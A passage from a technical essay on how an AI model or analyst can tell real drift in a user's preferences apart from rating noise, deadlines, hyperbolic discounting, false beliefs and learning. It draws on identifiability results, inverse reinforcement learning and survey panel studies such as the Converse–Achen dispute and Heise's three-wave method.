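The covariance is negative because an error that raises this week's rating is gone next week, so the rating tends to fall back. A step in the preference persists and has no effect on the following change. If the variance of the weekly changes is 1.2 and the covariance between successive changes is −0.5, then the error variance is r = 0.5 and the variance of the preference steps is q = 1.2 − 2(0.5) = 0.2.

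Longer gaps between ratings provide a check, because the difference between ratings k weeks apart should have variance kq + 2r, which is 1.2 after one week and 3.0 after ten. With these values of q and r, the Kalman filter eventually moves its estimate about 46% of the way towards each new rating. If the ratio of q to r were wrong, the filter would follow noise or miss drift.

These results assume that errors are independent from week to week, but errors caused by fatigue may not be. Suppose the user's preference never changes, but tiredness also shifts the ratings. Each week's tiredness is 0.9 times last week's plus a random disturbance, with an overall variance of 1, and the ratings still include an independent error with variance 0.5. The weekly changes again have variance 1.2, and the covariance is −0.51. The formulas give r = 0.51 and q = 0.18, so the analyst would find nearly as much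 drift as before, even though the user's preference has not changed.

In this case a long record would reveal the mistake. Tiredness comes and goes, so the variance of the difference between two ratings levels off at about 3, whereas under a random walk it would reach 11 after fifty weeks. But a preference can also come and go, and a change in the planner can be permanent, as when a new job leaves the user with less time to think. If tiredness followed its own random walk with step variance q_f, the ratings would determine only the sum q + q_f, however many ratings there were.

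### Recovering a hidden state

The choices of the user who moves between 0.9 and 0.3 follow a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of several unobserved states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and chooses with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves that for choices between two options and K hidden states, the probabilities of every possible sequence of 2K − 1 consecutive choices are enough to recover the model. For two states, sequences of three choices are enough.

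Pairs of choices are not enough to determine the four unknowns in a two-state model, which are a choice probability and a switching probability for each state. Pairs supply only two independent numbers, the overall share of summaries and the rate of agreement. Triples supply four independent numbers.

For the user in the table, choices one meeting apart agree 16.2 percentage points more often than 52%, and choices two meetings apart agree 14.6 points more often. The second excess is 0.9 times the first, and this ratio measures how slowly the state changes. Dividing the first excess by 0.9 gives an excess of 18 points at a gap of zero. That is twice the variance of p_t, so the variance is 0.09 and p_t typically lies 0.3 from its average of 0.6. Three summaries come in a row about 35.7% of the time, which shows that the user divides their time equally between the states. The choice probabilities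 in the two states must therefore be 0.9 and 0.3.

Counting does not prove the theorem, because some of the equations might be redundant. Allman and colleagues cite a model with 14 unknowns and 15 available numbers whose unknowns still cannot be recovered. Their proof relies on Joseph Kruskal's result about three-way tables. Given the state at the middle meeting, the choices before, at and after that meeting are independent of one another. Kruskal showed that a three-way table with this structure usually breaks down into its hidden parts in only one way, whereas a two-way table does not. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives an explicit procedure for three such observations, which involves finding the roots of polynomials and solving linear equations.

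The theorem has exceptions, but parameters drawn at random would almost never hit one. Recovery fails if the two states have the same choice probability, or if the state at one meeting has no bearing on the state at the next. Offering more options can reduce the number of meetings required. With three hidden states, the observer needs sequences of five choices when there are two formats, but only three choices when there are three formats.

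This result has three limitations when applied to preference drift. The analyst must know the number of states, which Allman and colleagues do not try to infer. The process must also be stationary, with the same long-run mixture of states throughout, which excludes a user who changes their mind once and permanently. Finally, the states are unlabelled, so a difference between them may not be a change in preference. Suppose the pair of documents stays the same and β is never negative. If the user chooses one document with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.3 in the other, their preference must differ between the states, but if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the second state could equally be one of inattention.

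A preference may also vary by degrees instead of jumping between a few states. In *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, Hu and Shum (2008) allow for this and for rules of change that differ from one period to the next. They show that five periods of data on many people are enough to recover how a continuous hidden state moves and how it affects behaviour, or four periods if the rules stay the same. Both results require that each period depend only on the one before it, and that the previous hidden state affect current observations only through the current hidden state and the previous observations.

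Hu and Shum also require the observations to be rich enough to reflect every difference in the hidden state. That rules out a continuous hidden state when the analyst sees only discrete choices, such as a choice between a summary and a report. Their example is a manager who decides each week whether to replace a bus engine, while the analyst sees the replacements and the mileage. In one version, the hidden state affects how far the bus travels, and their conditions appear to hold. In the other, it affects only how much the manager gains from keeping the engine, so after a replacement the mileage has the same distribution whatever the hidden state is, and the conditions fail.

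A preference is like the hidden state in the second version, because it affects what a person wants and may affect nothing else that an analyst can measure. The failure does not prove that such a preference is unrecoverable. Hu and Shum point out that a model with specific formulas for utility and noise may still be identified, but the identification would then depend partly on those formulas. An assistant might do better if it also recorded something continuous, such as how long the user spends reading each document.

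### Limits on unrestricted drift

Other theorems instead place no restrictions on how preferences change. They use random utility models, in which all apparent noise is variation in what the person values. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) let these values follow any process over time that past choices do not influence. They find that even this model rules out some behaviour.

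Suppose the assistant serves many users. At the first meeting, it offers half of them a summary or a report, and the other half a summary, a report or an audio version. The same share of each half picks the summary. The audio version must then have attracted only people who would otherwise have picked the report, so the users who picked the summary are the same kinds of people in both halves. At the second meeting, these two groups of summary users should therefore make the same choices on average, however their tastes have changed. If they don't, seeing the audio version must have affected later choices even among people who turned it down, which the kind of drift in the model cannot explain.

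Their framework also suggests a way to check for habit. The assistant could make each choice a lottery that occasionally delivers the document the user didn't choose. If tastes change by themselves, users who chose the summary should later behave the same way whether they received the summary or the report. A difference would mean that reading a document affects later choices, perhaps through habit or learning. Frick and colleagues credit the economist James Heckman with stressing in 1981 that analysts can mistake persistent tastes for an effect of past consumption.

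Learning is much harder to exclude. Frick and colleagues model forward-looking people who have fixed tastes but do not know them, and who receive information about those tastes between two periods. They show that, under a technical condition, behaviour fits this model exactly when it shows a weak form of inertia. If some people choose A when B is also available, and later face only A and B, at least a few of them must choose A again. This requirement also applies when the options are gambles.

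So if 99 out of 100 people who chose the summary later switched to the report, learning about fixed tastes could still explain it. The 99 might have found summaries slightly worse than they expected and the other person might have found them far better, so that the group's expectations were right on average. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell how large these surprises were, and so cannot object that the one person's surprise would have to be implausibly large.

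*Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2022) derives similar conditions for shoppers who choose within a budget in each period. Researchers can test these conditions statistically with records that follow the same people over time, without assuming anything about how tastes in one period relate to tastes in the next.

Analysts can also test whether fixed preferences plus noise fit real data. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares how often people choose a safe option over a risky one with how often their stated valuations favour the safe option. If both are noisy readings of stable preferences, only some combinations of the two rates are possible. The paper applies this test to economics experiments on risk, 323 from earlier work and 424 by McGranaghan and colleagues. Some of these fall outside the possible combinations,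 but the choice rates look largely consistent with stable preferences once the analysis accounts for an estimate of the average preference. A mismatch between choices and valuations could reflect how people answer each kind of question as easily as unstable preferences.

### Short records

The theorems on hidden states assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities, but real records are finite, which makes it much harder to separate q from r. If the true values are q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, estimating q from the two formulas with a hundred weekly changes gives a standard error of about 0.17, nearly as large as q itself. Maximum likelihood, which uses the whole series, reduces the standard error to about 0.08, but with only twenty weeks it is again about 0.17.

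Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, measured the problem by simulation. These ecologists use the same kind of model to separate animals' real movements from measurement error. In their simulations, the hidden quantity keeps 70% of its value at each step and a random disturbance is added. They set the standard deviation of the measurement error at 0.1 and that of the disturbance at seven values between 0.01 and 1. For each value they generated 200 series of 100 observations, then estimated both the parameters and the hidden quantity.

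In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the estimated hidden quantity was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. The worst results came when measurement noise was large compared with real change, which is when an analyst most needs to tell them apart. The method often estimated the measurement error as almost zero and so treated nearly every fluctuation as real change. The estimates then followed the observations closely but were far from the true values. An assistant that made this mistake would interpret every slip as a change in preference.

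Longer series helped, but the problem persisted even with 500 observations. Estimates were better for a pure random walk, like the one in the rating example, but some still fell to zero when the noise was ten times as large as the steps. Bayesian estimation with vague priors produced no estimates at zero, but its estimates were often biased, and Auger-Méthé and colleagues warn that these failures are harder to notice.

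The researchers first came across the problem in data on 15 polar bears, while trying to separate the bears' own movement from the drift of the sea ice. For three bears, the model estimated almost no error in the ice data and produced some of the highest estimates of how far the bears had walked. These bears had been on similar ice to the others, and the researchers had no reason to think the ice measurements were more accurate for them, so they doubted the estimates. An assistant that serves many users could make a similar comparison. If it estimated that a few users made no errors and constantly changed their preferences, the more likely explanation would be that the estimation had failed.

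Outside information about the noise was the most effective remedy in the simulations. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues gave the method the true size of the measurement error, the share of simulations with badly inflated errors fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. Ecologists can get such information by counting a population several times during one survey. Dennis and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that this can be more useful than adding surveys. For human preferences, the equivalent is to ask the same question twice in one sitting, when the person has had little time to change their mind.

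## Fixed preferences that produce changing behaviour

An observer who has measured the noise can still mistake other changes in behaviour for a change in preferences. People who want the same things as before may change their behaviour in a regular way because a deadline is approaching, a temptation has come within reach, they believe something false, or they are still finding out what they like.

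### Planning for a deadline

The user who opens the summary 90% of the time for ten meetings and 30% of the time for the next ten might have a presentation to give after the twentieth. Suppose they will remember only what they read in the last ten meetings, and each report they remember adds 3.05 to the value of the presentation. Reading a report in the first ten meetings doesn't help the presentation, so the summary is worth 2.2 more than the report. In the next ten, the difference is 2.2 − 3.05 = −0.85, so the summary is worth less. These are the differences one would infer from the record at β = 1, but neither θ nor β has changed.

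The user's later behaviour distinguishes drift from planning. A planner returns to summaries after the presentation, and if the presentation is postponed by a week, the planner switches to reports a week later. A user who has come to value detail for its own sake would keep choosing reports after the presentation, and postponing it would not change when they switched.

Deadlines can also help an observer tell apart two preferences that produce the same behaviour. In an earlier example, a user opened the summary instead of the report 30% of the time. The user either liked the report better in itself, or liked the summary better by 0.95 but wanted to be informed at the next meeting. At the last meeting before a deadline, there is no next meeting to prepare for, so a user who likes the summary better opens it 72% of the time, while a user who likes the report better still opens the summary 30%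 of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their person follows the Boltzmann rule for a fixed number of steps T. The observer knows β, the discount factor, where each action leads and what each final state is worth. Two conditions must then hold:

- Full access: starting from the initial state, the person could be in any of the states after T − 1 steps.
- Full action rank: for every possible sequence of actions, the observer lists how much discounted time the person can expect to spend in each state. With N states, N of these lists must be linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

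If both conditions hold and a time-constant reward fits the choice probabilities at every step, those probabilities determine that reward up to an added constant. With full access but without full action rank, several different rewards still fit. When each action has only one possible result, the person can remain in the initial state, and every other state is at most d steps away, a horizon of at least d + 1 steps is enough to meet the conditions. In the two-document example, the user stays uninformed by opening a summary and becomes informed by opening one report, so d is 1 and two meetings are enough.

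The proviso that a constant reward must exist lets an observer test for change. Over 20 meetings, the user in this example has 39 choice probabilities (one at the first meeting, when they are uninformed, and two at each later one). A constant reward has only three free numbers, so most changing behaviour fits no constant reward. In particular, if the user behaves the same way at two successive meetings, a constant reward implies that they behaved that way at every earlier one. This is because the same formula gives the value of being informed at each meeting from its value at the next, so once the value repeats, it is the same at every earlier meeting. Ten meetings at 90% followed by ten at 30% therefore rule out a constant reward.

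Yet the presentation explained that record with a constant reward by adding what the user remembers to the state. An observer whose model left out memory would have proved, correctly within that model, that the reward had changed, even though it had not.

The test also needs a lot of data. Cao and colleagues note that the observer has to see many finite episodes instead of one long one. A single project has only one last meeting, and one of the two users above is just 2.4 times as likely as the other to open the summary there.

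### Finding the fewest changes

If no constant reward fits, an observer can look for the reward sequence that changes least often. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay give an algorithm that does this exactly. It takes the person's choice probabilities at each step and works backwards:

1. Start at the end, where the value of whatever comes afterwards is zero.
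2. Pick an earlier step j and look for one reward r that explains all the behaviour from j to the end. This means solving the earlier equations that link the reward to the choice probabilities and the state values ν_t(s), with r the same at every step.
3. Find the earliest j for which these equations have a solution. A reward that explains a long stretch also explains the later part of it, so the algorithm can keep halving the range in which j must lie.
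4. Record a switch at j, treat the values at j as the new end values, and repeat for the steps before it until none are left.

Making each stretch as long as possible never requires an extra switch, because any other solution must have its last switch at the same step or later, and the same holds for the switch before it. The values at the start of one stretch cannot make the stretch before it harder to explain, because adding any function φ(s) to all the values in a stretch, and φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)] to its reward, leaves the equations true and the reward constant. So if one constant reward can explain a stretch, there is a suitable constant reward for any end values.

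Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents that moved around a 5-by-5 grid for 50 steps while their reward changed at five random times. The algorithm found all five changes both when it was given the exact choice probabilities and when it estimated them from 8 million runs. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000.

The algorithm found too few switches because it accepts any reward that fits the choices within a margin for sampling error. Smaller samples have wider margins, so fewer switches are needed to fit them. At the confidence level in these experiments, a single choice per meeting gives a margin of more than 2 on a probability between 0 and 1, so every reward fits. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about 500 repetitions of the same meeting. The algorithm would find no preference changes in one user's twenty choices, whatever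 those choices were.

If the observer knows the exact probabilities and has the right planner, the reward must have changed at least as many times as the inferred number of switches. Shehab and colleagues assume that it changed no more often than this, citing Occam's razor and arguing that the assumption makes rewards easier to interpret. The assumption suits a user who changed their mind once. But if the weight on detail rose by 0.15 before every meeting, the exact probabilities would give 19 switches and a moderate sample perhaps one. An observer with that sample would report a sudden change that never took place.

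### Temptations that draw near

The planners above stick to their plans. Many people do not, and a common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate it with k = 1 and a choice between $100 and $110 a day later:

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
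|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 55 |

A month ahead, the person prefers to wait for the $110. With nine days to go they are indifferent, and after that they prefer the $100. The discounting rule and the value of money do not change. Under exponential discounting, where each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor γ, the $110 is always worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100, so the choice never reverses.

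Such reversals are common in the laboratory. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, a 1995 experiment, 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter. But someone who plans to wait and then takes the smaller reward may also have become less patient in the meantime.

Three questions can separate hyperbolic discounting from a loss of patience. In the first session, a researcher asks whether a person wants $100 now or $110 in a week, and whether they want $100 in four weeks or $110 in five. Four weeks later, the researcher asks again about $100 now or $110 in a week. A hyperbolic discounter may take the $100, then the $110, then the $100. Someone who has become less patient takes the $110 both times in the first session and the $100 four weeks later. Both people broke their plan to wait, but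 only the hyperbolic discounter was impatient about immediate money in the first session.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, used this logic in experiments. At least half of the subjects kept to their earlier choices. Among those who did not, about half had stationary preferences, meaning that adding the same delay to both payments did not change which one they chose. Hyperbolic discounting cannot explain why these people reversed. They may have become less patient, learned something about their finances or answered carelessly, and a single reversal is not enough to tell which.

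Halevy also found that only three-quarters of the subjects who kept to their choices had stationary preferences, which suggests that a person's answers can change while their plans stay the same. Someone with rent due in four weeks might prefer $110 in a week to $100 now, but $100 in four weeks to $110 in five. When the rent falls due, they take the $100 as planned. An observer who asked only about "now or in a week" would see a reversal, though the person never changed their mind about any date. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a blog post on Halevy's result, makes the same point with a preference for having wine on one specific day.

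A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour also depends on whether they foresee their own reversals. Skalse and Abate work through an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Each comes one step after the last, and a value t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home, worth 0. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A "naive" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees this and never buys it, while a "resolute" one buys it and exercises because that was the plan.

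To an observer, the naive person seems to have lost interest in exercise. Offering the same membership again next year would help show whether they have, because a naive person would buy it again and someone who had lost interest would not.

Working out what a hyperbolic discounter values is harder than detecting the discounting. Suppose another person values buying the membership itself at 1, perhaps because it makes them feel virtuous, values exercising at −1, and places no value on its benefits. If this person is also naive, buying is still 1 better than going home and exercising is still 1 worse, so both people make the same choices with the same probabilities, at any β. But if we ignore the delays, exercise leaves the person who values its benefits better off by 14 and the other worse off by 1.

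Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. For naive and sophisticated people with Boltzmann noise, behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that shift the total value of every action in a state by the same amount. In nearly every environment that is certain to end, some rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly imply different best actions for a person who discounts the first step of delay differently. An assistant meant to help a user act as their more patient self would cannot learn how from their behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly how the user discounts.

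### False beliefs

Beliefs can reverse a choice just as sharply. Suppose an accurate summary is worth 2.2 more to the user than the report, and a misleading summary is worth 6.1 less than an accurate one. A user who thinks summaries never mislead opens them 90% of the time. If one bad summary convinces the user that half of them mislead, the difference falls to 2.2 − 6.1/2 = −0.85 and they open the summary 30% of the time. The assistant can both correct a false belief and test for one by showing the user that 99 of the last 100 summaries were accurate. If the user believes this, they will return to summaries if a false belief had put them off, but not if their preferences had drifted.

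Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise together. In their examples, a person walks through a small town to find something to eat. One walker heads for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and stops there. Another takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. The second walker may have been avoiding temptation, or may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed.

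The researchers asked people to explain these walks. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had preferred the cafe before, they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation. In a smaller experiment without that background, people more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences, and their three most likely explanations were the same as the model's.

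In a third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. Of these people, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. A version of the model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

With only 50 people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split. The walker was also invented, so the agreement shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that either was right. Evans and colleagues call for standards other than human judgement. Their model also assumes one fixed set of preferences across the three walks, with no drift, so it could not have inferred that the walker stopped liking donuts and later started liking them again.

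### People who are still learning

Unlike someone with a false belief, a learner produces the evidence that changes their mind through their own choices. Chan and colleagues show how much this matters to an observer who sees the choices but not their outcomes. If a person already knows what each option is worth and picks the best one most often, a robot that copies their most frequent choice can make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long it runs. If the person is a greedy learner, who always picks whatever has done best so far, the same method can fail permanently. For example, a user whose first report is poor goes back to summaries. The assistant then sees the user choosing mostly summaries and sends only those, so the user never finds out that most reports are good.

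Chan and colleagues also simulated five kinds of learner, each making five choices among four options. For three of the five kinds, an observer that assumed the learner already knew the values ended up with a worse estimate than if it had seen no choices. With the correct model of the learner, the estimate improved for all five.

One of these learners follows win-stay-lose-shift, a very simple rule of repeating a choice that worked and switching after one that did not. The person learns poorly because they keep going back to bad options, but an observer who knows the rule can tell exactly how each choice turned out by whether the person repeats it. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot assisting such a person can do as well as the best possible learner that sees the rewards directly.

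An observer who does not know the rule can easily mistake this learner for someone with drifting preferences. Suppose summaries prove useful 80% of the time and reports 60%. A user who follows win-stay-lose-shift then moves from summary to report with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.4. A fickle user who always opens the document they currently prefer, and whose preference flips with those same probabilities, produces the same distribution of choices, so no number of observed choices could distinguish the two. A record of which documents proved useful would quickly distinguish them, because the learner never switches after a useful document, while the fickle user's chance of switching does not depend on whether the document was useful.

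*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies an observer who does see the outcomes. In its simplest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the result is swapped. As ε approaches 0.5, someone who already knows these odds reveals less and less about which fruit they like, because both actions lead to nearly the same mixture. Someone still learning the odds reveals their preference by repeating an action that happened to yield the fruit they wanted and abandoning one that did not. So changes in behaviour can be more informative than steady behaviour, if the observer knows that the person is learning.

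Giles and Chan also tested observers who were wrong about how the person learns. In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer with no data would give the true one a probability of 4%. After watching 181 runs by a learner, an observer who assumed that the person was not learning had barely improved on that. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. For one learner in the middle of the range they tested, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the wrong rules. That is encouraging for an assistant, which will never know exactly how its user learns, although the wrong rules were all similar to the right one.

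### What a learner's choices can reveal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can be guaranteed under weaker assumptions about how the person learns. In their model, a learner repeatedly takes actions and receives rewards from a fixed function R*, while a predictor sees only the actions and guesses R* at every step. They consider two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner may use any method, as long as they do almost as well in the long run as if they had always taken the best action. Formally, the total shortfall over T steps,

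max_a Σ R*(a) − Σ R*(a_t),

must grow more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall tends to zero. A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann rule, but with their current estimate R̂_t in place of the true reward. The estimates must converge, in the sense that the errors |R̂_t − R*|, taken for the worst-estimated action at each step, add up to no more than some f(T) that grows more slowly than T, such as √T.

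The table shows what a predictor can learn, with an average error that tends to zero. The entries are the same whether there is one situation or many.

| What the predictor wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann choice probabilities that R* implies | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Possible |

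A predictor can find a no-regret learner's best action by copying the learner's last one. Because the predictor is always one step behind, its total shortfall exceeds the learner's by at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The predictor can't always learn the actions' values, because a no-regret learner may never reveal how much worse the other actions are. A user who opens the summary instead of the report at every meeting has no regret if the summary is worth 1 and the report 0, and also none if both are worth 0.5. The choices are identical, so at every step any guess about the values is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases.

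A Boltzmann learner makes occasional mistakes, and makes them less often when they lose more reward, which gives the predictor the missing information. The predictor picks the reward that would make the Boltzmann probabilities equal the choice frequencies so far. With two documents, the estimated difference in value is (1/β) log(n_A/n_B), where n_A and n_B count how often the user opened each. Error in this estimate comes from the randomness of the choices and from the learner's mistaken estimates. If f(T) is √T, both sources of error shrink roughly as 1/√T on average. The method requires β to be known and the sum of the values to be fixed.

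### If the reward changes or the learner never settles

These guarantees assume that R* is fixed. The guarantees for the Boltzmann learner also assume that the learner's estimates converge to R*. We can work out what a predictor would observe if either assumption failed.

Suppose the user knows their own preferences perfectly, and these preferences permanently change after the tenth meeting, so that P(A) falls from 0.9 to 0.3. At meeting 20, the averaging method still estimates that the summary is ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, when it is actually behind by 0.85. The estimate favours the summary until meeting 30 and does not come within 0.1 of the correct difference until about meeting 280. In general, after a change of this size, averaging ranks the wrong document first for twice as long as the old preference lasted.

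A predictor that copies the user's last action adapts much faster. Each change in the reward causes at most one extra mistake, as long as the learner keeps up with the changes. But the predictor suggests the worse document whenever the user has just picked it, which here is 30% of the time. It also makes the same predictions whether the user has changed their mind or discovered something, so its predictions can't show whether preferences have drifted.

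If the reward is fixed but the learner never settles, averaging can converge to a wrong answer. The user who follows win-stay-lose-shift opens the summary two-thirds of the time in the long run. With β = 1, the predictor estimates that the summary is worth 0.69 more than the report. The documents differ by 0.2 in how often they are useful, and the 0.69 reflects only how often the user switches.

The convergence assumption does limit how late a discovery can come. Suppose the report was better by 0.85 all along, but the user chose as if the summary were better by 2.2. Their estimate of the difference was off by 3.05, so they misjudged at least one document by 1.525 or more at every meeting. If f(t) is 5√t, these errors stay within the limit for ten meetings (15.25 against 15.8) but not for eleven (16.8 against 16.6). Learning could then explain a reversal after the tenth meeting, but a later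 one of the same size would have to be drift. With f(t) = 10√t, learning could explain it as late as the forty-third. The theory specifies only how fast f grows, not its multiplier, so the analyst has to decide how slowly people may learn before using the data as evidence against learning.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) has a more modest goal. It converts a learner's choice probabilities only into the learner's current beliefs about the differences in value between options, because without additional information the learner's actions reveal nothing else about the rewards. In the running example, this would give 2.2 and then −0.85, but would not show whether the user had corrected an old belief or acquired a new preference.

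*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows the reward to jump at unknown times while the people being observed are still learning. Its method updates the estimate of the reward in steps of constant size, rather than the shrinking steps that could be used for a fixed reward, so new observations never lose their influence. The estimate can therefore follow the reward after a jump, but the analysis assumes that the learners respond to the new reward as soon as it changes. If they took time to notice the change, the estimate would also be delayed.

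An assistant can better distinguish learning from drift if it knows what the user has already tried. If the user had read only two reports before the switch, both unusually good, learning would be a natural explanation. If the user had read a hundred documents of each kind and their quality had not changed, the user would have little left to discover, and drift would be more likely.

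## Studies that ask people the same question again

A survey that asks the same hypothetical question twice can rule out several of the explanations in the previous section, because respondents have no deadline to plan for and no outcome to learn from. They may still have picked up a new belief before the second asking, but noise and preference drift become the most likely explanations for a changed answer. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how to tell the two apart.

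### The dispute over unstable political opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse started the argument in 1964. He used a study that asked American voters the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

Converse also found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers two years apart would have been more alike than answers four years apart. He concluded that some people had firm opinions and the rest had none and answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. By his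 estimate, fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on it. For the other questions, he allowed for a small third group who had changed their minds.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions instead. In his model, people have opinions, but vague questions and answer categories make their answers vary around them. He estimated this measurement error and found that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. He also pointed out that Converse had reworded the questions for members of Congress, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

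A simplified version of the dispute shows why it was hard to settle. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, and any two answers from the same person agree 65% of the time, however far apart the interviews are. Converse's explanation would be that 30% of people have a firm opinion and 70% toss a coin, since 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. Achen's would be that everyone has a firm opinion but gives an answer that doesn't match it 22.6% of the time, since 0.774² + 0.226² = 0.65. Under both explanations, 47.5% of people give the same answer in all three interviews, and every other pattern of answers is also as common under one as under the other. Interviewing more people would therefore not distinguish the explanations, but a fourth interview would, because 38.8% of people would give the same answer every time under Converse's and 36.1% under Achen's.

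Both sides therefore looked at who gave the unstable answers. Converse found that people who raised an issue unprompted in their interviews had much more stable opinions on it, as one would expect if the others had no real opinion. Achen found that the amount of error differed only slightly between kinds of people, which suggests the questions were at fault. Later studies have not settled the matter. Some found that politically informed people gave more stable answers, though the difference was often small, and others found almost no difference.

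But neither side thought that many people had changed their minds. Zaller and Feldman (1992) conclude from panels of three and five interviews that almost all the instability in such answers is random. They add that two interviews cannot separate real change from random fluctuation. The same limit applies to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. In that study, ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and chose the same response as before 68% of the time. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) would treat low consistency of this kind as a sign that people have no real attitude, much as Converse did.

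### What a third answer adds

The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how three interviews can separate error from change. His method uses two quantities. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them. Stability is the correlation between their true attitudes at two times. The correlation between answers in two interviews is the reliability multiplied by the stability, so a low correlation could result from either. With three interviews,

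r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂,
r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃,
r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews and s₁₂ is the stability between them. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃.

This works because error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while change lowers a correlation more when the interviews are further apart. If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.72 and the first and third at 0.648, the reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.80. The stability between neighbouring interviews is 0.648 / 0.72 = 0.90. If all three correlations were 0.72, the stability would be 1 and error would explain all the inconsistency. Converse's data were close to the second pattern, though the formula does not show whether the error came from vague questions or from people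 without opinions.

Heise's method assumes that reliability is the same in every interview. Wiley and Wiley instead assumed that the amount of error stays the same, which allows reliability to rise if people's opinions move further apart. Both versions also assume that errors in different interviews are unrelated. Suppose people's preferences never change and the reliability is 0.80, but half of each error carries over to the next interview. Neighbouring interviews then correlate at 0.90, and the first and third at 0.85. Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.95 and a stability of 0.94, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that preferences were drifting and had been measured almost perfectly.

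Finally, the method assumes that people's attitudes in the third interview depend on those in the first only through those in the second. That assumption fails if people's attitudes vary around a personal norm and tend to return to it. Suppose their true attitudes correlate at 0.90 between neighbouring interviews and at 0.85 between the first and third, rather than the 0.81 the assumption implies. With a true reliability of 0.80, the formula gives a stability of 0.94 between neighbouring interviews instead of 0.90, which underestimates the change by nearly half.

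*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even minor violations of this last assumption can badly bias the estimated reliability, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when attitudes are unstable. In the example with correlations of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.648, the stability estimate of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.07 with a sample of 100 people, so it would not rule out perfect stability.

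In 2009, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver used Heise's method to study film ratings, which builders of recommender systems often treat as a true measure of a person's taste. When people rated the same films again, their two ratings differed by a root mean square of 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on which ratings the researchers compared. If tastes had not changed and the errors were independent and equally large, a single rating would typically be off by 0.39 to 0.58 stars. A recommender that predicted everyone's taste exactly would still miss single ratings by that much. The order of the films and the time of rating also affected the noise, which casts doubt on the assumption of constant reliability.

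### Asking twice in one session

Psychologists who study risky choices measure error more directly by asking each question at least twice within a session, with other questions in between, and repeating the procedure in later sessions. Their true-and-error models, developed largely by Michael Birnbaum, assume that a person's true preference stays the same within a session. Any disagreement between answers in the same session must then be error, and extra disagreement between sessions a change in the true preference.

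Suppose two answers from the same session disagree 10% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely in every answer, each answer is wrong about 5.3% of the time, because 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 = 0.10. Two answers from different sessions also disagree 10% of the time if the preference has stayed the same. If it has reversed, they disagree 90% of the time, because they match only when exactly one of them is an error. If c is the probability that the preference has changed, the disagreement between sessions is

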